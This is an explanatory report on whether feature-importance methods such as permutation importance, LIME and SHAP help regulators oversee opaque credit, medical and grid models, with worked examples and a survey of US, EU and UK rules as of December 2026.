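# Do feature-importance explanations help or harm the oversight of opaque models in credit, health and energy?

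## Feature-importance explanations and the dispute over them

A feature-importance explanation ranks or scores how much each input, or feature, contributed to a prediction model's output. Lenders, hospitals and energy companies use accurate models whose workings nobody can read directly, and they often attach a list of the features that mattered most. Regulators, auditors and the companies' own risk staff can then use that list to judge the model. Some argue that these lists let overseers find bias that would otherwise stay hidden. Others argue that the lists make harmful models look acceptable without making them any less harmful.

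Suppose a lender scores applicants with a boosted-tree model, a common type built from hundreds of small decision trees. The model puts one applicant's risk of default at 40%. The lender refuses the loan and, because US law requires it to give specific reasons, names "recent missed payment" as the main one. A regulator who reads this file learns that software ranked the missed payment first among the features for this applicant. The regulator does not yet know whether the model is accurate, whether it turns away one ethnic group more often than another, or whether the applicant would have got the loan with a clean record. How much of that the regulator can infer from the ranking depends on how the software produced it.

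### Why lenders use models they cannot read

Logistic regression, the older kind of credit model, multiplies each of a modest number of features by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability. Anyone who has the weights can redo the calculation by hand. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each a short series of yes-or-no questions about the applicant. The training software builds the trees in sequence, fitting each new one to the errors left by those before it. A single tree is easy to read, but several hundred together are not, because the effect of a missed payment is spread across many trees and depends in each one on the answers to other questions.

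Having many features makes a model harder to understand. *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), by the US nonprofit research centre FinRegLab, explains that machine-learning credit models typically use hundreds and sometimes thousands of features, many of them overlapping, whereas the developers of a regression would have picked a few that overlap little. The same feature can raise the predicted risk for some applicants and lower it for others. FinRegLab adds that some machine-learning models are not much harder to follow than a regression, so using machine learning does not necessarily make a model opaque. The term "black box" covers both models that are too complex to understand and models, however simple, that cannot be inspected because they are kept secret.

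Firms accept opaque models for the sake of accuracy. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) compared 33 methods on 14 loan datasets. Their main measure was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid; guessing scores 0.5. The best boosted-tree method, CatBoost, averaged 0.750. Its advantage over logistic regression depends on the data. On six large datasets with 15% of borrowers in default, CatBoost scored 0.770 and logistic regression 0.716. When the researchers removed defaulters until only 0.25% of borrowers were in default, logistic regression scored slightly higher, 0.689 to 0.683. In a separate experiment with only 750 borrowers to learn from, the two scored almost the same. The best method overall was TabPFN-3, a neural network trained in advance on artificial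 tables, which averaged 0.764 and is no easier to interpret than boosted trees. Baesens and colleagues still describe boosting, often paired with a separate explanation method, as the standard choice for highly accurate scorecards.

Borrowers may benefit from the accuracy too. About 20% of US adults, and almost 30% of Black and Hispanic consumers, have too little credit history for the most widely used scores. FinRegLab says better models, especially with new kinds of data, could reach creditworthy people without enough history. It also reports concern that the same models could widen existing disparities.

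A lender that keeps using boosted trees must still give a refused applicant a reason. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists four things it could offer: a regression weight, which boosted trees do not have; the feature that an approximation ranks as most important; the change that would have reversed the decision; or a sentence that a loan officer writes afterwards. Feature-importance methods supply the second. Their explanations are post-hoc, so a separate method computes them after training, and they may not match what the model does.

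### Permutation importance

The simplest of the methods goes back to Leo Breiman's work on random forests in 2001. An analyst first measures how well the finished model predicts on a table of past cases. Then the analyst shuffles one column of the table, so that every applicant receives a stranger's payment record while all their other details stay in place, and measures again. If the model relied on payment records, its predictions get worse. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, the manual page for a widely used software library, defines the importance of feature $j$ as

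$$i_j = s - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{k,j},$$

where $s$ is the original score and $s_{k,j}$ is the score after the $k$-th of $K$ shuffles. The manual's own example is a regression that predicts the progress of diabetes, with a score of 0.356 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Shuffling body mass index costs the model 0.176 of that, shuffling blood pressure 0.088 and shuffling sex 0.056.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, prefer a ratio they call model reliance, which is the model's expected error with the feature scrambled divided by its expected error with the feature intact. A value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the model does not use the feature at all. They chose the word "reliance" because the score describes only the model being tested. Several models can predict the same outcome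 almost equally well using quite different features, so a low score shows only that this model can do without the feature, and another model of the same accuracy might depend on it heavily. When two features carry overlapping information, both can score low in a model that uses both.

Permutation importance would show the lender how much the model's accuracy across all past applicants depends on payment records, but not why this applicant was turned down.

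### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed LIME for exactly that question. The name stands for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, and the method needs no access to the inside of the model. It starts from the refused applicant's record and generates thousands of altered copies in which some of the features take other values. It runs the black box on every copy and collects the predictions. Each copy then gets a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant, and LIME fits a simple model to the black box's answers, with the near copies counting most. In the usual version the simple model $g$ is linear, uses only a handful of features, and minimises

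$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $f$ is the black box, $x$ the applicant, $z$ an altered copy, $z'$ the simplified description of that copy, $D$ a measure of distance and $\sigma$ the width of the neighbourhood. The weights of the simple model are the explanation.

A LIME explanation describes a linear stand-in for the model, and the stand-in can be a poor one. In an example from FinRegLab, a model rates credit-card applicants as high risk only if they have more than two cards and also use most of their credit. No linear model can express that rule. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box is strongly nonlinear even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They recommended measuring the fit and reporting it. *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*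 (Hall, 2018) uses artificial data to show why this check matters. For one case, a boosted-tree model gave a probability of 0.30, while its LIME stand-in gave 0.47.

### SHAP

Many lenders have since moved from LIME to SHAP for individual decisions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) bases SHAP on a rule from cooperative game theory for splitting a joint payoff fairly among the players who contributed to it. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the payoff is the difference between the model's prediction for an applicant and its average prediction.

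The rule, named after Lloyd Shapley, imagines that the features become known one after another. Each time a feature becomes known, the prediction moves, and the feature gets credit for the movement. Since the credit depends on the order, the rule averages over every possible order. With $M$ features in a set $F$, and $v(S)$ for the prediction when only the features in $S$ are known, feature $i$ receives

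$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

As an example with two features, suppose the refused applicant has a recent missed payment and high card use. The predicted risk of default is 10% with neither feature known, 22% with only the missed payment known, 16% with only the high card use known, and 40% with both known.

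| Order in which the features become known | Missed payment adds | High card use adds |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payment first | 22 − 10 = 12 | 40 − 22 = 18 |
| Card use first | 40 − 16 = 24 | 16 − 10 = 6 |
| Average | 18 | 12 |

This applicant is 30 percentage points above the average. The explanation attributes 18 of those points to the missed payment and the other 12 to card use, so the lender reports the missed payment as the main reason.

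The two features add 12 and 6 points on their own. Another 12 points appear only when the features occur together, and the Shapley rule splits these equally between them. A reader who sees only the final values, 18 and 12, can't tell that 12 of the 30 points came from the combination. FinRegLab gives a more realistic example, a model in which late mortgage payments strongly predict default if the applicant owes more than $200,000. An explanation would list late payments and the mortgage balance as two reasons without conveying the rule that connects them.

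Lundberg and Lee justify the method with a uniqueness theorem. They asked for three properties: the shares must add up to the prediction, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's share must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Among explanations that give each feature a share and add the shares up, only the Shapley values satisfy all three. LIME as originally specified does not. This helps anyone who has to defend a ranking, but the theorem guarantees only that the shares are consistent with the quantities $v(S)$ used to compute them, and those quantities can be defined in different ways.

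Making a prediction with "only the missed payment known" is difficult because most models cannot accept a blank. In practice the software fills in the unknown features with values from other people's records and averages the resulting predictions. It usually assumes that the features are independent of one another, and when they are not, the ranking can put them in the wrong order. The number of subsets also doubles with every feature added, from 1,024 for ten features to more than a billion for thirty. General-purpose versions of SHAP therefore use a sample of the subsets, and too small a sample gives noisy values. For tree models, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) introduced a faster method that computes the values exactly, which helps explain why boosted trees and SHAP are so often used together.

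A lender can also compare a refused applicant with a specific applicant, such as one it accepted, instead of the average one. Nair, Feng and colleagues, who worked in model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed this "baseline" version for explaining refusals in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), partly because it takes little computation. The shares then depend on which applicant the lender chooses. If the accepted applicant also had high card use, card use gets no share of the gap, and the missed payment, as the only remaining difference, gets all of it. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that the shares add up exactly whatever the comparison, so an exact total does not show that the comparison was appropriate. An exact total also does not determine how to word a notice. If the lender groups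 related features, a large share for "revolving credit" could reflect high use of the limit, a high balance or a low limit, and each is a different reason to give the applicant.

So the 18 points are a portion of this model's output, relative to a chosen starting point. They do not show that missed payments cause default. An illness might have caused both the missed payment and the later trouble, and the model would score the applicant the same way. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes SHAP's limit as "Correlation not cause". The 18 points also do not show how much a clean record would improve the prediction. In the example, with card use still known to be high, dropping the missed payment from the calculation lowers the prediction from 40% to 16%, a fall of 24 points.

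FinRegLab distinguishes explanations that are "true to the model" from those that are "true to the data". The first kind shows how the model reached its score, which can help an applicant who has never missed a payment notice that the lender has the wrong record. The second kind tries to identify what actually drives default, and would be more useful to someone who wants to become a better credit risk. SHAP, as lenders ordinarily run it, produces the first kind.

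### One decision or the whole model

LIME and SHAP are local methods, which explain single predictions. Permutation importance is a global method, which describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. A feature can matter a great deal in one view and hardly at all in the other. If few applicants have ever gone bankrupt, bankruptcy may rank low globally and still decide the outcome for those who have.

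Local explanations can also be combined into a global one by averaging each feature's absolute SHAP values across everyone in the data. Hall did this with a public dataset of credit-card customers in Taiwan and a boosted-tree model that he had constrained so that each feature could push the predicted risk in only one direction. The top three features globally were the customer's most recent repayment status, the credit limit and the latest bill. For one high-risk customer, the likely reasons for declining further credit were that the most recent and fourth most recent payments were two months late and the third most recent payment was zero. Credit limit, the second most important feature globally, was not among them. A regulator who wants to know how the model behaves in general needs a different list from a customer who wants to understand their own result.

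### What an overseer might want the list for

People who argue about whether explanations "work" often have different jobs in mind. Four of them come up again and again.

- Finding bias. A model can produce a disparate impact, a difference in outcomes between protected groups under a rule that never mentions the groups. It may do so through a proxy, a permitted feature that carries information about a protected trait, as a postcode can about race. The list names the features that raised a score. It does not show which groups have the high scores.
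- Checking that the model is sound. Bank supervisors expect a lender to show that a model relies on relationships that make sense and will hold up when conditions change.
- Giving reasons to the person affected, who may want to correct an error, contest the decision or do better next time.
- Deciding whether anyone should use the model at all. That calls for a comparison with the alternatives, among them an interpretable model, one simple enough to read directly.

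FinRegLab treats the first three as separate areas of compliance, each with its own rules, and found that no single explanation technique performed best in all of them. The fourth is the broadest, and FinRegLab summarizes it as the question of whether it is right to rely on models that people cannot fully understand.

A list can serve one of these purposes and fail another, as in the case of the missed payment. In Hall's constrained model, the prominence of recent repayment status seemed sensible. Hall, Gill and Schmidt (2019), in *Proposed Guidelines for the Responsible Use of Explainable Machine Learning*, trained an unconstrained boosted-tree model on the same Taiwanese data. SHAP again highlighted the most recent repayment status, but this time they judged that the model relied on it far too much. The model often failed to predict default by customers who had recently paid on time, and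 repayment by customers who had recently paid late. They concluded that it was explainable but probably not trustworthy.

"Recent missed payment" would have accurately explained many of that model's refusals. It would have been accepted as a reason to give the applicant, and a regulator could easily have taken it as a sign that the model was working well. The analysts found the flaw by going on to examine the model's errors, sorted by repayment status. They chose to sort by that feature because of the explanation.

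### The two positions

Supporters of feature-importance explanations point out that an overseer with no explanation has very little to work with. A survey, *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), lists uncovering bias among the benefits of these methods, along with accountability when a decision goes badly wrong. That view has wide official backing. *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that deal with explainability also deal with fairness. The best concrete argument comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who recall a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model trained on it would look excellent in testing and be useless on new patients. They argue that nobody would notice this from the predictions, but an explanation would list the ID number as a reason, and any doctor would see that something was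 wrong. However, their argument is about what an explanation would have shown, and it relies on an obviously absurd flaw, while a proxy for race seldom looks so odd. Supporters also point to appeals, since an applicant who does not know the reason for a refusal has nothing to contest. Those in the industry add that good explanations let people keep the accuracy of complex models.

The sceptics answer that a plausible list can do harm because it satisfies people and makes the model harder to distrust. *Explainability in machine learning*, by Cickovic and Serafino, both on the staff of the Bank of England, warns of "a false sense of understanding" and of confidence that the evidence does not warrant. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues more strongly that a post-hoc method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs cannot reliably certify that the model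 is fair. Someone defending an unfair model can also pick or engineer an explanation that makes it look fair, a practice known as fairwashing. Many sceptics conclude that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models in the first place. The paper by Ribeiro and colleagues that introduced LIME cites earlier findings that explanations make people more willing to accept film recommendations and other automated systems. It counts this as a benefit if the explanations are faithful, but a regulator has reason to fear that explanations will also make people more willing to accept a bad model.

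The two positions are compatible, and Hall takes both in a paper he presented at a workshop in August 2019. He worked at H2O.ai, a company that sold software for computing such explanations, and he promotes them in the paper. He explains how to produce them, publishes code and suggests using SHAP to generate the reasons that lenders must give to refused applicants. On the first page he also warns that people can misuse explanations as "faulty safeguards for harmful black-boxes", and he mentions fairwashing. For decisions that can change or end a life, he recommends interpretable models, along with explanations and tests for disparate impact.

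Hall and colleagues later argued that explanations help people understand a model, but that grounds for trusting it come from looking for errors and comparing outcomes across groups. They also describe a use that neither camp discusses much, in which outsiders apply explanation tools to a company's secret model to expose its bias against the company's wishes. Their approach to oversight works if a regulator who reads the explanation "recent missed payment" also asks for the model's error rates and its refusals by group. A regulator who stops at the explanation would be an example of the problem the sceptics describe.

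## What the rules in credit, health and energy require to be explained

The law determines whether a regulator can ask for more than an explanation and what a refused applicant gets to read. A US lender must give the applicant a short list of reasons. A company that supplies a sepsis predictor inside an American hospital's record system must describe to the hospital's staff how it built and tested the tool. A European grid operator that forecasts demand with an opaque model doesn't have to give anyone an explanation under the EU's AI Act, at least as the European Commission currently reads it. Feature rankings suit the US lender's duty best, but even there they can fall short. Several of these rules changed in 2025 and 2026, and most of the changes reduced or postponed what companies have to explain.

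### Reasons for a refused borrower in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) gives rejected applicants the right to a statement of the specific reasons. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires these to be the principal reasons. A lender can't simply answer that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or fell short of its internal standards.

Most of the details in the official interpretation of Regulation B favour feature rankings. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. It also need not give a long list, since more than four reasons are unlikely to help. However, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason because the applicant would find its connection with credit puzzling.

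The interpretation also describes two ways of picking reasons from a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed, or below the average for all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, as these invented figures show.

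| Factor | Applicant's points | Average among those who just passed | Average among all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 30 (10 short) | 45 (25 short) |
| Card use | 15 | 28 (13 short) | 30 (15 short) |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 18 (8 short) | 30 (20 short) |

The applicant's main problem is card use when compared with those who just passed, but the payment record when compared with all applicants. The lender may lawfully send the list of reasons from either comparison.

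SHAP reproduces these shortfalls exactly when the model is a scorecard. If the total is a sum of points, $f(x)=\sum_i g_i(x_i)$, the Shapley share of feature $i$ works out as

$$\phi_i = g_i(x_i) - \bar g_i,$$

where $\bar g_i$ is the average number of points for that feature in the comparison group. For the payment record and all applicants this gives 20 − 45 = −25. The choice between the two official comparisons is therefore the same choice of baseline that Nair and colleagues faced when they adapted SHAP for refusals. The official methods assume separate points for each factor, which boosted trees do not have, so a lender that uses them has no simple way to show that SHAP's results are "substantially similar".

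The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, addressed complex models in two circulars. In circular 2022-03, it told lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to identify the specific reasons for a refusal. In a footnote, it warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders had to be able to validate the approximation, which might not be possible with less interpretable models. Circular 2023-03 covered the wording of notices. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to give details such as the type of business.

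The CFPB withdrew both documents on 12 May 2025, according to its official list, *Withdrawn Guidance*. The withdrawal removed the bureau's most direct statement that lenders must check the ranking against the model, but it did not change the statute or Regulation B. Neither exempts complex models, so a lender must still give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit. A ranking can meet that duty if it identifies the factors that led to the refusal and the lender describes them precisely enough.

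### Disparate impact and model validation

A notice of reasons concerns one applicant. For decades Regulation B also recognised an "effects test", under which a lender could break the law without meaning to discriminate if it could not justify a practice that had a discriminatory effect. The test did not require anyone to explain how a model worked. Analysts would compare refusals across groups, and if they found a gap, feature rankings could help them trace it to particular inputs and look for a model with a smaller gap.

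The CFPB has now removed the test. It proposed the change in November 2025 and published the final rule on 22 April 2026. The rule took effect on 21 July. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, the bureau adopted the rule as proposed after about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Venable, another law firm, notes in *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) that the bureau had already stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement. It now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

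The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs sued on 27 May, arguing in their complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), that the rule contradicts fifty years of consistent authority from Congress, regulators and courts. They did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule binds lenders while the case continues. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor reports that the judge's schedule for written arguments runs to 12 January 2027. It expects the losing side to appeal, and thinks the Supreme Court might well agree with the bureau.

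According to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized*, lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. For credit cards, ECOA as the bureau now reads it still requires the lender to give a refused applicant a reason, such as "recent missed payment", but no longer makes the lender answer for unjustified differences in its refusal rates. Sceptics of feature rankings worry about this kind of arrangement, though the bureau created it because of how it read the statute, not because of explanation software.

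A ranking could still matter in a case about an intentional proxy. If a lender's own analysis ranked postcode highest, and the lender knew that postcode tracked race, an investigator would want to know why the lender kept it in the model. The ranking would show that the model used postcode, but the investigator would need other evidence of what the lender intended.

Under the 2011 guidance SR 11-7, supervisors also expected a bank to document a model well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked, its assumptions and its limits. The three federal bank agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's version is SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the new guidance in a bulletin, OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

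Validation under the new guidance still has two parts relevant to explanation. The assessment of "conceptual soundness" examines whether the model's design makes sense, and outcomes analysis compares its predictions with what happened. A feature ranking helps validators assess conceptual soundness by showing whether the model relies on inputs that a credit expert would expect. It helps much less with outcomes analysis, which requires data on actual results.

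The agencies' definition of a model covers quantitative methods that apply statistical theory, which would include boosted trees. They excluded generative and agentic AI, and they expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. Large banks are therefore still advised to understand their credit models, but the guidance contains no enforceable standards, and the OCC says in its bulletin that merely ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". The bulletin also rescinded the OCC's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models. The agencies plan to ask for public input on banks' use of AI.

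### Meaningful information about a credit score in Europe

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted those words on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the credit company had reached it.

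The court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, and the complexity of the operation did not excuse the company from explaining it. The court also linked the explanation to the right to contest the decision, since people can hardly challenge a score if they do not know what produced it.

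The judges said, as an example, that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, which a SHAP ranking does not contain. For the applicant with the missed payment, the lender would have to rerun the model with a clean payment record and report whether the applicant would have passed. A ranking could still help to show which data mattered, so a company might provide both. A LIME explanation with a poor fit would be harder to defend, because it describes a stand-in for the model, and the court wants an explanation of the procedure "actually applied".

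The ruling also limits trade secrecy. A company that believes the explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. These overseers may therefore see more of the model than the applicant does.

Article 15 is narrower than the US duty to give reasons. The right to an account of the logic arises when a decision is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. In an earlier case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, the court held in December 2023 that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. That reasoning does not cover a lender that gives the score little weight.

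UK courts may consider the 2025 ruling but do not have to follow it. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, wrote its own guidance, *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*, with the Alan Turing Institute in 2020. It covers LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals, which it calls "supplementary explanation tools". Under the guidance, an organisation that chooses a black-box model should first weigh the risks and be able to justify the choice. It should then pick tools that suit the setting, understand their limits and turn their output into reasons that the affected person can use. By this standard, a bar chart of SHAP values still has to be turned into an explanation. The guidance is not a statutory code, so an organisation can meet its legal duties in other ways.

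### The AI Act's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for systems it classes as "high-risk". Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed, from the deployer, which uses it, though a bank that builds its own scoring model is both.

Under Article 13, a provider must design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and limitations, where appropriate how well it performs for particular groups, and where applicable what it can do to explain its output. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its results and override them, and they must stay alert to the tendency to rely on a machine too much.

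A SHAP display could be one of the interpretation tools that Article 14 refers to. It would not cover accuracy, limitations or performance by group, which Article 13 requires separately. As written, the Act therefore calls for much of what Hall and colleagues recommended.

Lenders do not have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, moved the start of both articles for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products, including medical devices, have until 2 August 2028. The legislators mainly cited delays in technical standards and in appointing national authorities.

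Article 86, as reproduced in *EU AI Act*, gives an affected person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The decision must rest on the output of a high-risk system under Annex III, have legal or similarly significant effects, and in the person's view harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. It need not be fully automated, so a loan officer's signature would not defeat the claim, although it might under the GDPR. A feature ranking could supply some of the "main elements", but the lender would also have to explain how much weight the officer gave to the score.

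The start date of this right is unclear. The amending regulation did not postpone Article 86, so on its face the article has applied since the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027. The amended Article 111 also exempts systems already in use when those rules start, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Read together, these provisions mean that Article 86 covers few or no systems in December 2026, though a court could read them differently.

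Under Article 111, a private lender could put a boosted-tree model into service in November 2027 and keep it outside the high-risk rules for as long as it made no significant change to the design. Lenders refit their models on new data, so how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on whether refitting counts as such a change.

A lender will struggle to argue that its scoring model is not high-risk. The Act lets a provider exempt a system after its own assessment if, for instance, the system performs only a narrow procedural task. But the exemption is never available for profiling, the automated evaluation of people from their personal data, which credit scoring ordinarily involves. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) propose a narrow reading of the exemptions and treat a system that scores material for a human to assess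 as more than procedural. Kowalski (2026), a partner at the law firm DAC Beachcroft, explains in *AI Act* that human involvement does not change the classification either. The Commission published its drafts in May, and Kowalski expected final versions by the end of 2026.

Some of the 2026 changes help people who want to audit outcomes. A lender cannot compare refusals by ethnicity without data on ethnicity, which the GDPR restricts. Under the new Article 4a, providers and deployers may process such data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The article does not require deployers, or providers of systems outside the high-risk category, to look for bias. The amended Article 77 lets public bodies that enforce equality law obtain documentation about a system through the market surveillance authority, which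 could eventually give them much more information than a list of features.

### Clinicians, patients and medical software

In health care, most of the explanation goes to the clinician. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but in 2016 Congress excluded some programs that support clinicians' decisions. To qualify for this exclusion, a program must let the clinician independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on them. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify, however well its maker explains it.

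The FDA's guidance, revised in January 2026, recommends that developers describe in plain language how the algorithm works, what data it is based on and how they validated it. Suppose a program recommends checking a patient for sepsis and ranks blood lactate and heart rate as the main contributors. The clinician can look up both values in the chart and judge whether they are alarming. The ranking does not show how often the program misses sepsis or whether the developers tested it on similar patients, so they have to provide that information separately.

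In health, an explanation can decide whether the FDA oversees software as a device. A developer that meets the other conditions for exemption has a commercial reason to argue that clinicians can follow the program's reasoning. If a feature-importance ranking makes clinicians feel that they understand the program when they do not, it could help remove FDA oversight without replacing it. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger here than in US consumer credit, where giving notice of reasons does not exempt a lender from any other rule.

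In June 2024, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published transparency principles that apply to software the FDA does regulate. They encourage manufacturers to tell users about a device's purpose, development, performance and limitations, and about its logic "when available", which leaves room for devices whose logic nobody can state. The principles are not binding, and a feature ranking would be at most one way to convey the logic.

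A separate US rule, HTI-1, covers prediction tools that come with certified electronic health records. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, issued it in January 2024 and gave developers until the end of that year to supply "source attributes", which are facts about each tool. According to the *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) from HIMSS, a health-technology association, these include the tool's output, its intended use, uses outside its scope, and descriptions of the training and test data. Developers must also disclose whether the tool uses specific demographic data or social determinants of health, such as housing. Users must be able to access all this in plain language from within the record system.

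Source attributes describe the tool as a whole. The California Attorney General (2026) compares them to a nutrition label. They can show a hospital that a model uses race as an input, which a feature ranking for one patient might not reveal if race had little effect on that patient's score. They do not explain why the model gave a particular patient a high score. A developer could therefore satisfy HTI-1 without computing SHAP values, and SHAP values alone would not satisfy it.

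ONC's HTI-5 proposal would "fully remove" these requirements, which ONC now calls AI model cards. It would also drop 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revise seven, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC's stated aim is to reduce burden and cost. ONC still listed HTI-5 as a proposal in late August 2026. The change to decision-support tools would take effect with a final rule, so HTI-1 still binds developers until then.

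The AI Act gives patients in the EU a weaker right to an explanation than it gives borrowers. Article 86 applies only to systems under Annex III, whereas medical devices generally become high-risk through Annex I, the Act's list of product laws. Someone whose diagnosis relied on an AI device will therefore usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86. The exceptions are health-related uses that Annex III lists, such as emergency triage and the pricing of health insurance.

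The device's manufacturer will owe explanations to the hospital under Articles 13 and 14 from August 2028. These duties may be narrowed, because the European Union has told the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product law that offers equivalent protection can apply instead. The GDPR gives a patient a right to information about the logic of a decision only if the decision is solely automated, and a doctor normally makes the final decision.

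### Grid operators and their forecasts

Annex III also covers AI used as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas, heating or water. Under the definition as amended in 2026, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The legislators added that optimising performance or improving efficiency is not in itself a safety function.

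Much of the machine learning that grid companies use would fall outside this definition, according to the European Commission's draft examples. A system that forecasts energy demand to optimise the grid is not high-risk, because other equipment handles safety. A system that warns the control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk either, because the warning is one precaution among several and a human operator decides what to do. An AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network, however, does meet the definition.

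One less convincing example is a model that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand, for instance every 15 minutes. The Commission accepts that a fault in such a model could mislead market traders, affect grid stability and cause supply problems, but it would still leave the model out of the high-risk class because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm. Yet a power failure could endanger people on home medical equipment, and the definition includes components whose failure endangers health. Whether imbalance forecasts stay outside the class will depend on how direct a link the final guidelines require.

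From 2 December 2027, Article 13 will require the provider of a high-risk grid system to give the operator information about it. A feature ranking might help a control-room engineer notice that a model was reacting to a broken temperature sensor. Members of the public will get no explanation, because Article 86 expressly excludes critical infrastructure. One likely reason is that these systems control equipment and seldom make decisions about identifiable people. The exclusion would not apply to an energy supplier that used AI to check a household's credit, since Annex III lists credit scoring under a different heading.

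In May 2025 Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, published guidance on the ethical use of AI. Ofgem asks companies to manage AI in proportion to its risks, so that its use is safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance draws on the UK government's general principles for AI, which include "appropriate transparency and explainability". A company could use feature rankings to help meet that principle. The guidance sets out good practice and does not give customers a new right to an explanation.

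The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Sector and rule | Who explains to whom | What they must or should explain | Would a feature ranking be enough? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit: ECOA and Regulation B | Lender to refused applicant | Specific, principal reasons | Yes, if accurate and precisely worded | In force |
| US credit: circulars 2022-03 and 2023-03 | Lender to refused applicant | How the duty to give reasons applies to complex models | Only if the lender could validate it | Withdrawn 12 May 2025 |
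| US credit: effects test in Regulation B | Lender to regulator or court | Justification for a discriminatory effect | No | Removed 21 July 2026; lawsuit pending |
| US banks: model risk guidance (SR 26-2) | Bank's model developers to validators and supervisors | Conceptual soundness and results | In part | Current since 17 April 2026; not enforceable |
| EU credit: GDPR Article 15 and C-203/22 | Scoring company to the person scored | Procedure and principles actually applied | Doubtful on its own | In force |
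| UK credit and other sectors: data regulator's advice | Organisation to affected person | Usable reasons, with a justified choice of model and tools | In part | Advice, not a statutory code |
| EU credit: AI Act Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and its staff | How to interpret and oversee the system | In part | From 2 December 2027 |
| EU credit: AI Act Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | In part | General start date 2 August 2026; little or no practical effect yet |
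| US health: decision-support exclusion | Developer to clinician | Basis for the recommendation | In part | In force; FDA guidance revised January 2026 |
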